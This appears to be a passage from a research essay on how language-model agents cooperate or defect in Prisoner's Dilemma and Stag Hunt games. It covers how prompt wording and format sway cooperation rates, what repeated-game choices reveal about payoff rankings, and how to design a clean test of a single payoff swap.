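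The effect of the format also depended on the opponent. The researchers repeated the comparison between the paragraph and the bullet list with four fixed opponents: one that always cooperated, one that always defected, one that copied the model's previous move and one that chose at random. The bullet list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against these opponents and by 75 points against a copy of itself. The effect was also larger against a copy for Claude Haiku 4.5, by 46 points, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, by 29, but it was 9 points smaller for DeepSeek V3.2.

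Retaliation may explain why the effects grew for the three models, since it can turn a series of rounds into a Stag Hunt. If one agent becomes slightly less willing to cooperate, the other has a reason to defect, and the pair may move from mutual cooperation to mutual defection. An opponent that always cooperates never retaliates, so tests against fixed opponents could seriously underestimate how much a change in wording would affect two assistants negotiating with each other.

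Rewording the same information can change whether a model cooperates. When Kundu and colleagues told agents how different they were (e.g. "30% different") instead of how similar ("70% similar"), Gemini 3 Flash hardly changed its behaviour, but Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped cooperating altogether and Gemma cooperated only when the difference was 0%. Some models also cooperated when the prompt mentioned a similarity score but said it was currently unavailable.

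### Do these choices reveal a ranking?

Predicting an agent's behaviour from the map requires knowing how it ranks the four payoffs. A user can rarely look this ranking up, and the agent's choices reveal only part of it. In a two-by-two game, even a perfectly consistent agent's choices show only whether it prefers R or T and whether it prefers S or P. The agent never has to choose between R and P, because it can't move from one to the other unless the other player also changes its move.

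The two comparisons narrow the 24 possible rankings to six. For example, an assistant that discloses to a partner that discloses and hides from one that hides could have the Stag Hunt, Assurance or Coordination ranking, or one of three rankings that put joint hiding first. The comparisons are enough to predict the assistant's best responses, but not to tell whether it prefers joint disclosure or joint hiding, which matters if the two sides can negotiate.

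Repeated games make it harder to infer an agent's preferences from its choices, since it may cooperate now to get cooperation later. The last round avoids this problem if the agent knows it is the last. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and never in the tenth, so it may have preferred defecting against a cooperator (T) to mutual cooperation (R) all along. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth round, where people typically do so 10% to 20% of the time. Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, or may not have reasoned about the end of the game.

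Even if the model does value cooperation, a cooperation rate of 57% fits more than one ranking. The payoffs are the same as in the earlier example of partial altruism, where a player gives the other's payoff a weight of a. If a is above two thirds, the player has the Concord ranking and always cooperates, so a model that acted this way in 57% of its replies and selfishly in the rest would match the figure. If a is about 0.46, the player has the Chicken ranking, and the mixed equilibrium also has a cooperation rate of 57%. The two explanations imply different behavior toward an opponent that is certain to cooperate.

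A more basic problem is that the apparent ranking can depend on the prompt. In an earlier version of their audit, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), Ye and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 points more per round against an opponent that always cooperated when its persona was written as a table than when the same content was written as a paragraph. Cooperating with such an opponent earns 3 points and defecting earns 5, so 2 is the largest difference possible, and the agent with the table must have defected practically every time and the one with the paragraph practically never. Those choices alone would suggest that the first agent ranks T above R and the second ranks R above T, so the change of format had the same effect on behaviour as a high swap.

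Which model appears more cooperative also depends on the test. GPT-5 Nano cooperated in 1.5% of Affonso's repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, compared with about 56% for Gemini 3 Pro. The order reversed in the single-round stories of *GT-HarmBench*, where two copies of GPT-5 Nano both cooperated 49% of the time and two copies of Gemini 3 Pro did so 9% of the time.

These results don't rule out stable preferences in narrower settings. Several models in the similarity experiments behaved consistently when the payoffs grew, and in *GT-HarmBench*, models made their usual choice in 92% of repeated runs of the same prompt. But a ranking inferred from one prompt reflects both the model and the prompt, so it may change when the prompt is reworded.

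### What a test of a single swap would need

None of these experiments isolates the effect of swapping two outcomes in one player's ranking. *TMGBench* and the repeated games of Akata and colleagues include neighbouring games, but *TMGBench* tests whether models can find equilibria, and Akata and colleagues group their results by game family. The other comparisons also change the other player's ranking, the payoff sizes or the story.

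A test could start with the workshop Stag Hunt, where R=4, T=3, P=2 and S=1 for both assistants. The experimenter would raise T for only one assistant, in steps such as 3.5, 3.9, 4.1 and 4.5, and keep everything else fixed. The model's behaviour should change abruptly between 3.9 and 4.1 if it responds to the ranking of the payoffs, whereas cooperation should decline gradually both below and above T=4 if it responds to the size of the gain.

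Running two versions of each game would help separate a model's preferences from its beliefs about the other assistant. In the first, the prompt states that the other assistant has already disclosed, so the model only chooses between R and T. In the second, both assistants choose at the same time. A model that discloses in the first version and hides in the second still prefers R to T but doesn't trust the other assistant to disclose. The experimenter should also test the assistant whose payoffs haven't changed, because in a Stag Hunt the damage depends partly on how that assistant responds. This test should be run both with and without telling it about the other's new payoffs.

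The test also needs a harmless swap for comparison. With the Assurance ranking (R>P>T>S), raising P from 3.9 to 4.1 while R stays at 4 is a high swap of the same size, but it doesn't change the best response to a partner that has already disclosed. If a model starts hiding from such a partner anyway, it is reacting to the new numbers or to the new favourite outcome. A similar reaction to T=4.1 would then not show that the model had noticed the temptation.

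Researchers should test each game in several wordings and formats, with the options in random order, so they can compare the effect of the payoff swap with the effect of rewording. If the swap lowers cooperation by 20 points but a bullet list lowers it by 75, the payoff ranking is a poor guide to what the agent will do. Researchers should also report results separately for each model, since opposite reactions can cancel out in an average.

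Detecting small effects requires many more runs than most of these studies used. Distinguishing a 50% cooperation rate from a 60% one takes nearly 400 independent choices per condition, at a 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Ten replies are enough to spot a model that switches completely, but if all ten are defections, the true cooperation rate could still be as high as 26%.

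In all these experiments, the prompt supplied the payoffs or the story, so they tested how models respond to a changed game, not whether models learn a user's preferences correctly. An assistant like the ones in Project Deal must infer those preferences from a short interview. An experimenter could write two interviews that differ only in whether the user prefers joint disclosure or hiding alone, then ask the assistant how the user ranks the outcomes and have it play the game. Comparing the interview, the stated ranking and the choices would show whether an error arose when the assistant learned the preferences or when it acted on them.
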